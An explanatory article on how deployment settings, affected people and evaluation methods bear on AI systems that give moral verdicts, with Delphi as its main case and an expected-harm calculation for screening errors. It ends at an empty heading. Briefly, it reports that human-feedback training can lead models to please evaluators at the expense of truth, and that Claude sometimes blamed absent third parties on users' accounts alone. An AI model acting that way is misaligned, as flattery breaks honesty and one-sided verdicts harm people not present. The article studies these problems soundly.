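# How deployment settings and affected people shape the design of AI systems that make moral judgements

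## Moral-judgement systems and the people around them

A moral-judgement system is an AI system whose output states what is right, wrong or morally preferable in a particular case, or whose output people use to decide this. Some answer typed questions about everyday conduct, while others estimate what treatment an unconscious patient would have wanted or rank patients waiting for an organ. The output on a single case is a verdict. "Moral" has its ordinary meaning here. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar take morality to concern what one ought to do, where failing to do it could justify guilt or blame.

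The harm a mistaken moral verdict can do depends on who is using the system and why. A system might answer "it's okay to stop treatment" to a visitor on a research website who asked about an imaginary dying patient out of curiosity. If that verdict is wrong, nobody is harmed. But the same answer might go to a daughter whose father is unconscious in intensive care and whose doctors want her decision tomorrow. It might also go to a hospital ethics committee, which reads it alongside the patient's medical notes before advising the doctors. In these two settings, a mistaken verdict could lead to the patient's death or, if the system wrongly favoured continuing, to weeks of treatment the patient would have refused.

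The question people are asking also changes with the setting. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, point out that the answer to "should I do my homework?" depends on whether the asker is thinking of desires, goals or rules, and that only the question about rules could count as ethical. The visitor probably wants to know about morality in general. The daughter may be asking whether her father would have wanted this, and the committee whether law and hospital policy allow it. If the system answers "it's okay", none of them can tell from that which question it has answered.

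### Five forms of system

A general judge evaluates almost any action from a short description. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, Delphi, a research model trained to predict the moral judgements of people in the United States. For "helping a friend" it returns "it's good", and for "helping a friend spread fake news" it returns "it's bad". Delphi receives only the description, with no information about who is asking or what will happen next.

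A model of people's choices in one domain has a much narrower input. It takes two or more options, each described by a fixed list of features, and outputs either the option that people would choose or a score for each. To build one, researchers show many people pairs of cases, record their choices and work out how much weight each feature carried. The question might be which of two patients should get a kidney, or whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Such a model produces no output for questions about lying or theft, and even within its domain it cannot give weight to a feature that its designers left off the list.

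A preference predictor takes information about a patient who can no longer decide, and it estimates which treatment that patient would have chosen. The estimate is not phrased in moral terms, but it belongs here because a relative or a hospital may treat it as the answer to what they ought to do.

A conversational adviser works from a person's own account of a situation, often over many messages, and returns advice, reasons and sometimes questions. The person can add facts, object, or rephrase until the answer changes.

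The remaining form is a component that scores, ranks or blocks what another system has produced or is about to do. Jiang and colleagues attached Delphi to a program that writes short stories, where it picked the most morally positive sentence from several candidates. Other researchers have used it to steer software agents away from harmful actions in a text-based game. No one has to read these verdicts. Delphi therefore counts as a general judge on its website and as a screening component in the story program, though the underlying model is much the same.

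### Advising, deciding and screening

How a system's verdict is used depends on the role people have given the system. When the system advises, a person receives the verdict and still makes the choice. When it decides, the verdict takes effect without anyone choosing in that case. When it screens, it uses the verdict to hold back, flag or reorder what a person or another system has proposed, and whatever passes goes ahead.

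Snoswell and colleagues similarly distinguish artificial moral advisers, which support a human user, from autonomous agents, which operate in the user's place. They argue that an agent needs more than an adviser's ability to give good answers. Unless its designers can foresee every ethical consideration it will face and resolve the conflicts in advance, the agent has to reason about ethics while operating and act on its conclusions.

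Philosophers have worried about how much an adviser should do. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) sets out the case against handing over moral decisions, which is that people might do the right thing more often, but their own moral abilities would not improve and could deteriorate. In a milder proposal, "auxiliary" enhancement, users supply their own moral principles, directly or indirectly, and the system recommends how best to follow them in the case at hand. This respects the user's judgement, but some people have terrible principles, and helping them to be consistent does harm. The paper's remedy is to expose users to correct and convincing moral reasoning, which requires somebody to determine what correct reasoning is.

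Advising and deciding are also harder to separate in practice than on paper. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants received advice on a moral dilemma, attributed to either ChatGPT or a moral advisor. The advice influenced their judgements under either label, with or without a supporting argument. A person who formally makes the choice may in fact be passing on the system's verdict. Screening options can also amount to deciding. If a filter removes "stop treatment" from a list before a doctor sees it, the doctor has no chance to disagree.

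### Descriptive and normative judgement

A descriptive judgement is a claim about what some group of people think is right, such as "Most people asked think it acceptable to stop treatment in such a case." A survey could show that claim to be false. A normative judgement is a claim about what is right, such as "It is acceptable to stop treatment in such a case." Someone can accept all the survey's results and still reject this second claim.

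Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, formally distinguish a descriptive task from a normative one. The descriptive task is to predict, for a moral question q, the distribution P(j | q, π), which is how often members of a population π would give each possible judgement j. The normative task is to produce, given q and a moral theory T, a judgement j and a justification r that validly derives j from the principles of T, applied to the morally relevant features of the case.

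A system can succeed at one task and fail at the other. It may reproduce a population's answers exactly without a valid derivation for any of them, or reason validly from T to a conclusion that most of π rejects. Kierans and colleagues give the example of harm, which nearly everyone cares about. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone affected, while a follower of Kant refuses to use a person merely as a means, whatever the total harm. Knowing that a population cares about harm is therefore not enough to determine which approach it would want a hospital to take. The formal definition also leaves open whether T is correct. A valid derivation shows only what follows if it is, and philosophers still disagree about which theory is correct.

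*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) reports that language models favour fairness, both when asked what would be right and when they have to make the decision themselves. Yet they predict that people will often act out of loyalty to those close to them. Advice from such a model can therefore seem far from how the person asking, or anyone they know, would behave.

Predictions of what people think turn into prescriptions quite easily. Developers collect descriptions of situations, each paired with somebody's judgement, and train a model to give the most likely judgement for a new situation. Talat and colleagues observe that the result, at best, imitates the particular population that supplied the judgements, at the time it supplied them. But the output reads "it's wrong", with no mention of that population, when the accurate statement would be that the people who labelled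 the data would probably have called it wrong. Talat and colleagues conclude that a model that issues moral judgements cannot remain merely descriptive, whatever its makers intend, because a moral judgement ranks states of the world by how they ought to be.

They also object to averaging people's moral judgements. In a well-known contest, people guessed the weight of an ox, and the mean guess was very close to its true weight, which a scale could confirm. No comparable check exists for a moral average, and the average can reflect prejudice, since in parts of Europe a majority holds hostile views of Roma people.

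Jiang and colleagues argue that learning from many people's judgements of simple cases leaves less room for researchers to impose their own values than writing down principles would. They also cite evidence from law, anthropology and psychology that moral systems have much in common. They do not claim that the judgements in their data are correct, and they state that Delphi is not ready to be an authoritative guide to daily life. Treating its predictions as norms does little harm when nearly everyone agrees and has good reason to. The problem arises when people disagree, as they often do about stopping treatment.

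Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, ask what a machine should do when 70% of annotators believe an action is right and 30% believe it is wrong. The percentages alone don't determine the answer. Most participants in the Moral Machine experiment, a large online survey about self-driving cars, preferred that a car hit overweight people rather than athletes, but Fraser and colleagues think that surely nobody should program this preference into a car. Choosing an action when opinion is split requires a further rule, such as following the majority or referring any case with less than 95% agreement to a human. That rule is itself a normative choice, and a rule that is sensible for a website could be reckless in an intensive care unit.

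### The deployment setting

The deployment setting is the place where people use a system, and five questions define it. The table lists the answers for the verdict about stopping treatment.

| | Web visitor | Daughter | Hospital committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks? | A stranger with no patient in mind | A relative who must decide for her father | A group that the doctors have consulted |
| Who acts on the verdict? | Nobody | The daughter, then the doctors | The doctors, on the committee's recommendation |
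| On whom does the result fall? | Nobody directly | The father, and the family | The father, the family, and later patients if the case sets a pattern |
| What rules apply? | The website's terms of use | The law on who may decide for a patient | The same law, and the hospital's own procedures |
| Who can contest it? | The visitor, by ignoring it | Other relatives and the doctors, but not the father | The family and the doctors, through the hospital or a court |

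People's moral judgements shift with the role they occupy. Van Berkel, Tag and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence*, cite research in which the professional identity people assumed, such as manager or engineer, soldier or medic, substantially changed how they judged. A system that matches people's judgements as bystanders may therefore not match the judgements they would make as nurses or next of kin.

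People's ability to contest a verdict depends partly on whether they can see it. Talat and colleagues note that the European Union's data protection law gives people a right to challenge automated decisions that affect their rights or legitimate interests. They then imagine an autonomous system that makes a moral prediction beneath several layers of software. The person affected would see only the final action and would have little basis for challenging the prediction behind it.

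A model's setting can change while the model stays the same. Delphi's public demonstration had drawn over four million queries when Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) wrote *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, and it carried a notice that people should not use its outputs as advice. The notice was part of the website, so a verdict copied into an email to a relative would arrive without it.

### The people affected

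The user is the person or institution that receives the verdict, such as the daughter. The decision subject is the person the verdict is about and who is affected by the result, such as her father. One person can be both, as when someone asks about their own conduct. A verdict can also have several subjects. For example, "patient A should get the kidney" is just as much about patient B.

A third party is someone the verdict affects who is neither the system's user nor the verdict's declared subject. If a man asks a chatbot whether he should put up with his partner's behaviour, the answer also affects the partner, who is not in the conversation. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes real conversations of this kind, in which the company's chatbot, Claude, sometimes agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong, based only on the user's account.

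"Stakeholder" is the broadest term. It covers anyone with a legitimate interest in the system, including users, decision subjects, third parties and those accountable for its use, such as the head of the intensive care unit.

The people whose judgements supplied the training data are easy to overlook. Van Berkel and colleagues point out that a system trained on human labels leans towards the moral standards of its labellers, who are often online workers from one country. Delphi's labellers were mostly educated, white Americans. Talat and colleagues add that such workers lose control of their judgements once training begins, because the model recombines them into new verdicts that no individual worker holds or is responsible for. A worker who labelled a sentence about a quarrel between flatmates has no say in whether the system later answers the daughter.

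General-purpose language models now fill all three roles, though nobody built them specifically for any one. The same model may advise a user, act as an agent and check another model's output. Anthropic found that users sought personal guidance in roughly 6% of a random sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. The company says it did not design Claude to give medical guidance or professional care, but people asked about medication doses and infant care. Some said they had come to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional.

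## What tests of moral judgement measure and what they leave out

Researchers usually test a moral-judgement system by giving it cases that people have already judged and counting how often its verdict matches theirs. Delphi is a good example because Jiang and colleagues described its data, training and failures in unusual detail, first in 2021 and again in a revised version in 2025, and its critics examined it just as closely.

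### From a sentence to a verdict

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements of short texts. Jiang and colleagues assembled it from four existing datasets. The largest, Social Chemistry, pairs everyday situations with judgements and supplied about 1.5 million entries. The rest came from short stories containing moral and immoral actions, social media posts that annotators had checked for offensive content, and simple scenarios labelled right or wrong. Talat and colleagues traced much of the text to Reddit, particularly "Am I the Asshole", a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was at fault. The judgements came from crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, who were mostly the educated, white Americans mentioned earlier.

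The team converted all this into two formats. In the yes/no format, the model has to agree or disagree with a statement such as "women cannot be scientists". In the free-form format, it has to classify an action as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and add a few words such as "it is rude". The team made some of the data with simple rules, for example by changing "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and reversing the expected answer. They also added circumstances to bare actions, so that the model would learn from "speaking loudly in a library" as well as "speaking".

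The model itself is T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It had already gone through a round of training on common-sense questions, because many moral judgements depend on facts. Nobody can judge whether to let a child touch a socket with a coin without knowing about electricity. Training on the Norm Bank then adjusted the parameters again. Talat and colleagues write the usual objective for such training as minimising

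−Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

where sₙ is the nth text and jₙ is the judgement that an annotator gave it. The sum gets smaller as the model assigns higher probability to what the annotators wrote. Nothing in it depends on whether they were right.

When somebody types "killing a bear", Delphi answers "it's wrong". Adding "to save a child" changes the answer to "it's okay", and adding "to please a child" instead leaves it at "it's wrong". In a set of 259 situations that Jiang and colleagues wrote to test such additions, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's, and by the same amount in 74.5% of cases. This is a real ability, and the language models of 2021 were much worse at it.

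### What 92.8% agreement measures

On items that Delphi had not seen in training, its verdicts agreed with people's judgements 92.8% of the time. GPT-4 scored 79.5% and the older GPT-3 60.2%. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and has since replaced it, so these figures do not show how Delphi would compare with a current model. The comparison also favoured Delphi, which had trained on a huge number of questions in the same format, judged by the same kinds of people. When the team put worked examples into GPT-3's prompt, its score rose to 82.8%, so a good part of the original gap came from GPT-3 not having seen what sort of answer was expected.

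The scoring was fairly forgiving. The line between "good" and "discretionary" is often unclear, so the team merged the two classes when calculating accuracy and scored only the distinction between "bad" and everything else. For verdicts given in words, three crowdworkers judged whether each of 1,000 sampled answers was plausible, and the majority view counted. People can find an answer plausible without being willing to give it themselves or to act on it.

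An overall score also doesn't show which groups the errors affect. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted an error whenever Delphi disagreed with one. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements. The error rate was zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation but about 6% for groups defined by wealth or class, among whom poor and homeless people fared worst. Some of these errors may be misreadings, since "have the right" can describe how the world is as well as how it should be. With the wording "should have the right", the error rate fell to 0.2%, although Delphi still denied some rights to homeless people and to people from North Korea.

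Other errors do not show up in the score. Delphi classifies eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it unclean and offensive. A test drawn from the Norm Bank would be unlikely to detect this mistake, because annotators from largely the same American population supplied both the correct answers and the training data.

High agreement also doesn't show what principles a system follows, if any. Delphi rates running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. As Fraser and colleagues point out, a utilitarian and a deontologist (who holds that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences) could both accept that ranking, although the deontologist would call both acts wrong. They therefore gave Delphi adapted versions of psychologists' questionnaires. Its answers agreed with every item implying that all people's welfare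 counts equally, and with none implying that harming someone can be justified for the greater good. They gave the most weight to care and fairness and the least to loyalty to one's group. Fraser and colleagues had predicted that Delphi would resemble its young, English-speaking, North American annotators, and it largely did. A hospital in a place where family loyalty counts for more would adopt these priorities along with the model, and could not tell this from the 92.8% figure.

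### The public demonstration

The Allen Institute for AI, where much of the team worked, put Delphi on a public website on 14 October 2021, with the first paper. According to Fraser and colleagues, people began posting examples of its flawed verdicts almost immediately. The researchers then changed the site to make clear that Delphi was strictly a research demonstration, and updated the software to stop it giving racist and sexist verdicts.

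The Delphi site carried a notice against treating its outputs as advice, but it worked like an advice service. A visitor could type "Should I yell at my co-worker?" and get a direct answer. *The Guardian* introduced Delphi as a bot that gives instant moral judgements. The millions of queries do not show how many people wanted to know what to do and how many were joking or trying to break the system. Delphi had no way to distinguish between them and would have given them all the same verdict to the same question.

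The visitors' queries helped reveal weaknesses in the system. Jiang and colleagues later selected 78,131 of them for retraining, including about 16,000 on race and 13,000 on gender, subjects on which the held-out test had shown little sign of trouble.

### Objections to the task itself

Talat and colleagues call systems of this kind "unsafe at any accuracy" and do not think better data would solve the problem.

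Part of Talat and colleagues' case is that Delphi judges text as a substitute for a situation, and the text may not even settle what happened. In "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", the cheeseburger could be the weapon or something the victim has. Even an unambiguous sentence leaves out most of what a person on the scene would know, such as who is involved and what happened between them before. Talat and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Kathryn Francis and others, in which people chose differently when they read a moral dilemma than when they had to act in a virtual-reality version of it. A dataset of written judgements captures only how people respond to the written version. The daughter deciding about her father in intensive care may respond more like the people in virtual reality. The experiment does not show which response is better, because people in the virtual scene might notice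 something important that the text omits, or they might panic.

The data also mixes moral judgements with judgements of other kinds. Delphi returns "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee while pregnant and for drinking coffee as a Mormon, though the first is a health question and the second a religious rule. It also labels drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is sensible advice, but it would be odd to blame anyone for ignoring it.

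A further objection is that a system that has to return one verdict cannot keep both sides of a disagreement. Jiang and colleagues present the diversity of their annotators' judgements as a strength, and it would be one in a survey, which aims to record what different people think, but training pushes a single-verdict system towards the most common answer. Talat and colleagues add that majorities have often been wrong, as they were about slavery and homosexuality, and that moral views improved because people argued with the majority. Nobody can change Delphi's verdicts by arguing with it. Talat and colleagues describe deriving norms from existing judgements in this way as "populism without democracy".

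Finally, no one is answerable for the verdict. The crowdworkers never made that particular judgement, and a model cannot be held responsible for anything. If the developers say they have only reported what people think, a person harmed by a verdict has nobody to complain to. Calling Delphi a predictor doesn't help that person, since its outputs still work as prescriptions.

Some of these objections apply mainly to the technology of 2021. A current conversational model can process several pages about a patient, ask what the patient said before falling ill, and separate a medical reason from a religious one. The model can't fix the lack of accountability, but an institution using it can. For example, a hospital could require a named doctor to sign and answer for every decision, which a public website cannot do for its visitors. Talat and colleagues would prefer to avoid automated moral judgement,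 and point out that seat belts make cars safer without understanding ethics. That approach suits many kinds of software, but people ask general-purpose chatbots moral questions whether or not developers designed the chatbots to answer them, and even a refusal affects what those people do next.

### The reply from Delphi's authors

Jiang and colleagues accept that learning from a crowd can reproduce the crowd's prejudices. Their answer comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one might find moral principles by studying patterns in people's judgements of cases. He later added that principles of justice must also be able to overturn widely held judgements, a two-way process that philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Delphi, the system Jiang and colleagues built, carries out only what they call the bottom-up half, learning from people's judgements. They experimented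 with two ways of adding the top-down half, in which principles correct those judgements.

One of them, Delphi+, is Delphi retrained on the selected queries from the website. Its error rate on the human-rights test was 0.7%, about half that of the original Delphi. The researchers chose the topics, but crowdworkers again supplied the correct answers. The improvement is useful, but it comes from asking crowdworkers more questions about race and gender, and the method includes no principle that could override their answers.

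The other, a hybrid system, does include principles. Given a sentence such as "mass genocide for greater good", it produces paraphrases, splits the sentence into parts, and runs Delphi on the pieces. It also applies rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". The result is a collection of judgements, each positive, neutral or negative, and some of them conflict. The program then chooses which ones to keep by maximising

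Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, subject to xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the program keeps judgement i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is that judgement's weight. The second sum runs over the conflicting pairs, where xᵢⱼ must be 0 if the program keeps both judgements and can be 1 if it drops at least one. The program therefore gains a point for each conflict it removes and loses the weight of each judgement it drops. A majority vote among the remaining judgements gives the verdict. In the genocide example, the program discards the positive judgement of "achieve a greater good", and the final verdict is negative.

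The weights determine how much the principles can influence the result. Delphi's own judgements of the full sentence and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, while each judgement derived from a rule has a weight of 1. Under the formula, conflicts with two retained judgements are enough to eliminate a rule, while eliminating one of Delphi's full-sentence judgements takes four. "Do not kill" is therefore one fairly weak consideration among many, whereas for Rawls a principle of justice can require people to give up a view that most of them hold.

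The hybrid scored 3.7 points higher than Delphi on difficult queries from the website and 2.0 points lower on ordinary Norm Bank items. But answers to the difficult queries were marked against the majority vote of five annotators, so if the hybrid had rightly overruled a prejudiced majority, this would have counted as an error. The experiment shows that rules can stop a model making mistakes that most people would recognise, such as approving of genocide, but it could not show that the rules correct people's own mistakes.

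Adding principles also means that somebody has to choose them, which is the difficulty the bottom-up approach was meant to avoid. Jiang and colleagues say that they used Gert's list as a demonstration and do not endorse it over others. That is reasonable for a research project that they say is not an authority, but a hospital adopting a similar system would have to pick a list and defend its choice to the patients.

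### Whether a benchmark can certify a system as ethical

The criticisms of Delphi leave open the possibility of a better test, but LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that no benchmark could establish that an AI system is ethical. A benchmark consists of a dataset and a metric, which is a rule for scoring a model's answers against the dataset. The dataset for an ethics benchmark would have to record which action is right, where one for image recognition records what each picture shows.

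Many existing tests of moral judgement rely on moral dilemmas. In the best known, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy person off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people say they would divert the trolley but not push the person. Some utilitarians would do both, and a follower of Kant would at least refuse to push. Philosophers invented these cases to expose such conflicts, and LaCroix and Luccioni argue that a tester who marks one answer as correct misunderstands what the cases are for.

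A tester could instead use the answer most people give. The score would then measure agreement with those people, as it does for Delphi. LaCroix and Luccioni worry that a carmaker could train its self-driving system on survey responses, score highly against the same survey, and advertise its car as more ethical than a competitor's.

A test can measure more than agreement only if there are moral facts and the tester has some way of knowing them. Moral realism is the view that such facts exist, and philosophers disagree about it. Emotivists think that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and so is neither true nor false. Error theorists think that all such claims are false, because nothing in the world makes them true. LaCroix and Luccioni do not take a side, but they object that people who build ethics benchmarks assume realism without arguing for it. A vision system can learn to recognise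 unicorns, even though unicorns do not exist, because pictures of them exist and people agree about which pictures they are. Similarly, a benchmark could record social conventions without assuming moral facts, as long as it is not called a test of ethics.

Their remaining argument would hold even if realism were true. A system can face endless situations, and any dataset will contain few examples of the rare ones. Some of these will occur once the system is widely used. Mishandling an unfamiliar case can do serious harm in medicine, whereas the worst result for a chess program is a lost game.

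These arguments are strong against the claim that a high score makes a system ethical, but weaker against moral testing in general. Driving tests and medical examinations can't foresee every situation either, and they are still worth having. Some moral failures are also clear on any serious ethical theory. If a system approves of genocide because it would create jobs, a tester can reject it without first settling whether moral facts exist. A bad result can therefore be enough to rule a system out, even though a good result can't guarantee that the system is ethical.

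LaCroix and Luccioni suggest that researchers talk about values instead of ethics, because this makes them state which values they mean and whose. For instance, a hospital might decide that a patient's known wishes should take priority over the family's. A test could then measure how consistently a system follows that rule, but the hospital would still have to justify the rule.

### Testing for competence

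Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and several co-authors made a different proposal in *Nature* in February 2026. They distinguish moral performance, which means giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which means basing those answers on the considerations that matter morally. For example, a system that recommends stopping treatment because the patient refused it in writing should recommend something else for a similar patient who asked for everything possible. If it gave the first answer only because cases described in similar words usually end that way, it might well give the second patient the same answer. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a system will keep performing well in new cases, and they identify three problems in testing for it.

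The most obvious problem with these tests is that a model may be imitating. Language models have read the standard moral puzzles and much commentary on them, so a good answer may come from memory. Many are also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model towards answers they like. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* notes that this can teach a model to please its evaluators even when this makes its answers less truthful. Haas and colleagues therefore want adversarial questions that are new to the model and designed so that the expected-sounding answer is wrong. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, mentions one of their examples, a case of artificial insemination in which a father becomes a half-brother. The case sounds like incest, and a model relying on that resemblance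 might condemn it for a reason that does not apply.

Haas and colleagues use the term "moral multidimensionality" for the way many considerations, moral and otherwise, combine in a judgement. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but most people would excuse it if the lie protected a surprise party. It makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. They propose systematically changing such details in one scenario to see whether a model responds to those that matter and ignores the rest.

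Pluralism is harder to handle through test design because moral standards differ between cultures and areas of life, while companies release the same model worldwide. The paper suggests that developing separate tests for different cultures may take an international effort.

Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told UAB Reporter that he does not think current systems have moral competence, though future ones might. The proposal improves on counting matches because it also covers why an answer changes. But it still depends on moral assumptions. The writer of the surprise-party test must first decide that the party excuses the lie, and a strict Kantian would disagree.

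### Results from recent tests

Snoswell and colleagues criticise existing evaluations for concentrating on whether models match human judgements about carefully selected cases. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* finds that researchers' conclusions about models differ according to how they define moral competence. Some researchers, for example, measure how a model responds to a list of basic moral values, and others give it tests that psychologists developed for people.

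*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) scored five abilities rather than only the verdict: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, judging how important each one is, explaining why it matters, reaching a coherent overall judgement, and recognising when more information is needed. It compared leading language models with lay people and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the lay people on the short ethical scenarios used in earlier studies. But on new scenarios that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several of the models did significantly worse than the lay people.

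The reversal suggests that the standard scenarios make the task easier for the models, because they leave out almost everything that doesn't matter. In a real case, the daughter might describe her father's career, her argument with her brother and the food in the hospital canteen, and mention in passing that her father once said he never wanted to live on a machine. A system that is excellent at weighing the considerations in a summary could miss that remark. Somebody could write the summary first, but that person would then be doing the part of the task that was difficult for the models.

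Results like this go out of date quickly because the models change. In Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a researcher who builds such tests describes how early language models performed so badly that aiming for even minimal moral competence seemed hopeless, until training models to follow instructions improved their performance. The reversal that Kilov and colleagues found is therefore better evidence about the tests than about today's models. Because scores on tidy scenarios did not predict scores on messy ones, a hospital considering a new model would need to test it on messy scenarios itself.

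Yejin Choi and Sydney Levine, who both worked on Delphi, have since helped to develop a test that does not depend on a single correct verdict. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria, written by experts, for what good reasoning about each scenario should include or avoid. The criteria include noticing a consideration, weighing a trade-off and making a practical recommendation. Two models can reach opposite conclusions and both score well. Neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, coding and science reliably predicted its score, so an institution cannot assume that the best model for analysing scans will also be the best at reasoning about whether to continue treatment. Experts may find it easier to agree on criteria than on a verdict, but the criteria are still those experts' views.

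### When a verdict should change

Models often change their verdict when the question changes, and many of these changes, though not all, show unreliability. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that relabelling the two options in a dilemma from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' choices, although no moral theory treats an option's label as a reason for choosing it. Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave substantially different, and sometimes opposite, answers to the same question depending on whether they chose from a list or replied briefly in their own words.

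Software settings can also change a model's verdict. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks among the likely ones at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. Two hospitals could get different verdicts from the same model on the same case because their technicians had chosen different temperatures, so a test result holds only for the settings used in the test.

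Some random variation would be defensible in a purely descriptive system. If 70% of people think an action is acceptable, a simulation of the population should return "acceptable" about 70% of the time. But if families used such a system, two with identical cases might get opposite answers purely by chance.

Consistency can also be a fault. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. Models' ratings then resembled people's significantly less, though the size of the drop varied by model. This can happen because a model reacts to new wording that people rightly ignore, or because the new wording changes what the person in the scenario is doing, and people revise their rating while the model keeps its old one. For example, replacing "she took his keys to rob him" with "she took his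 keys to stop him driving drunk" changes her purpose from harming him to protecting him. A test that rewords questions and counts how often the answers stay the same would reward a model for missing that difference.

A system's verdict on a case should stay the same when only morally irrelevant features change. It should change when the morally relevant features change in a way that affects what someone ought to do, with everything else held the same. A test needs to check both conditions, because a system that answers "it's wrong" to every case would get a perfect score on the first even though it always fails the second.

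The hard part is sorting the features into r and n. In the intensive care case, the order in which the daughter lists the options clearly belongs in n, and her father's written refusal of treatment belongs in r. The family's religion is harder to place, because it could be good evidence of what the father wanted or could reflect only what his relatives want. A utilitarian thinking about other patients would count the cost of his care as relevant, but many doctors would refuse to consider it at the bedside.

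A user's location should also change some of a system's judgements but not others. Advice about table manners should differ between Delhi and Chicago because what counts as an insult depends on local custom. But a system should not become more tolerant of violence against a minority because most people where the user lives dislike that minority. A tester who counts every difference between countries as bias would penalise the system for adapting its advice about manners. If the tester instead counts every difference as cultural sensitivity, the system would win approval for tolerating the violence.

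A score for context sensitivity therefore depends on a list of what ought to matter, and the list for a classroom exercise may be wrong for a hospital. The researchers who write these tests normally draw up the list themselves. In the hospital, the daughter, the doctors and former patients would each have reasons to add or remove items.

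## How the setting changes the cost and meaning of an error

Two moral-judgement systems with the same test score can do very different amounts of harm in use because they make different mistakes. A system that identifies wrongful cases can miss a wrongful case or raise a false alarm by flagging an acceptable one. The total harm depends on how common wrongful cases are in the setting and how much harm each miss or false alarm does there.

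### Calculating expected harm

The expected harm from N cases is

N[p(1 − s)m + (1 − p)(1 − t)f]

Here p is the base rate, the share of cases that are wrongful. The sensitivity, s, is the share of wrongful cases that the system flags, and the specificity, t, is the share of acceptable cases that it passes. One miss costs m and one false alarm costs f, in the same units. Of N cases, Np are wrongful, and the system misses a share 1 − s of these at a cost of m each. The second half of the formula calculates the cost of false alarms in the same way.

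In an invented example, model P has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and model Q has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Both have a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.875, so a test that reported only this number would rank them equal.

A large employer tries both models on 10,000 messages drafted by an AI assistant, to catch deceptive or insulting ones before they go out. Only 2% of the messages are deceptive or insulting, and the employer thinks holding up a harmless message is as bad as sending a harmful one, so m = f = 1. It also tries the models on 10,000 complaints of misconduct, 40% of which are justified. Flagging a complaint opens an investigation. The employer considers dismissing a justified complaint five times as bad as investigating an innocent person, so m = 5 and f = 1.

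| | Misses | False alarms | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, model P | 10 | 1,960 | 1,970 |
| Messages, model Q | 40 | 490 | 530 |
| Complaints, model P | 200 | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| Complaints, model Q | 800 | 300 | 4,300 |

Q is better for the messages and P is better for the complaints. P catches 15 percentage points more of the wrongful cases than Q, but also flags 15 points more of the acceptable ones. It therefore does less harm than Q only when a miss is more than (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm, where p is the share of cases that are wrongful. That threshold is 49 for the messages and 1.5 for the complaints.

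What happens after a flag matters just as much. If the employer dismissed flagged employees without investigating, it might set f to 10 instead of 1. On the same complaints, P would then cause 13,000 units of harm and Q would cause 7,000, so Q would become the better model.

The verdict "it's wrong" is also less reliable for messages than for complaints. When P flags a message, it is right about 9% of the time, because the 1,960 false alarms far outnumber the few wrongful messages. When it flags a complaint, it is right 76% of the time. A manager who had learned to trust P's flags on complaints would usually be wrong to trust them on messages.

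The employer should also consider using neither model. If it sent all the messages unchecked, 200 wrongful ones would go out, causing 200 units of harm, which is less than with P or Q. A screen with Q's sensitivity would reduce total harm only if it flagged fewer than 160 of the 9,800 acceptable messages, and Q flags 490.

Statisticians have used versions of this calculation for decades. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy, the share of all cases a model gets right, is a special case in which both errors do equal harm. On the complaints, Q is more accurate than P (89% against 86%) but does nearly twice the harm. Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, including one devoted to fairness and accountability.

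Many models produce a probability, and somebody chooses how high it must be before the model flags a case. If the probabilities are reliable, the threshold that does least harm is f/(m + f). This is 1/2 for the messages and 1/6 for the complaints, so the employer should investigate a complaint even if misconduct is fairly unlikely. P and Q could be the same model with different thresholds. The calculation treats each case separately, so it does not apply to allocating a fixed number of kidneys, where choosing one patient means refusing another.

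### What the formula leaves out

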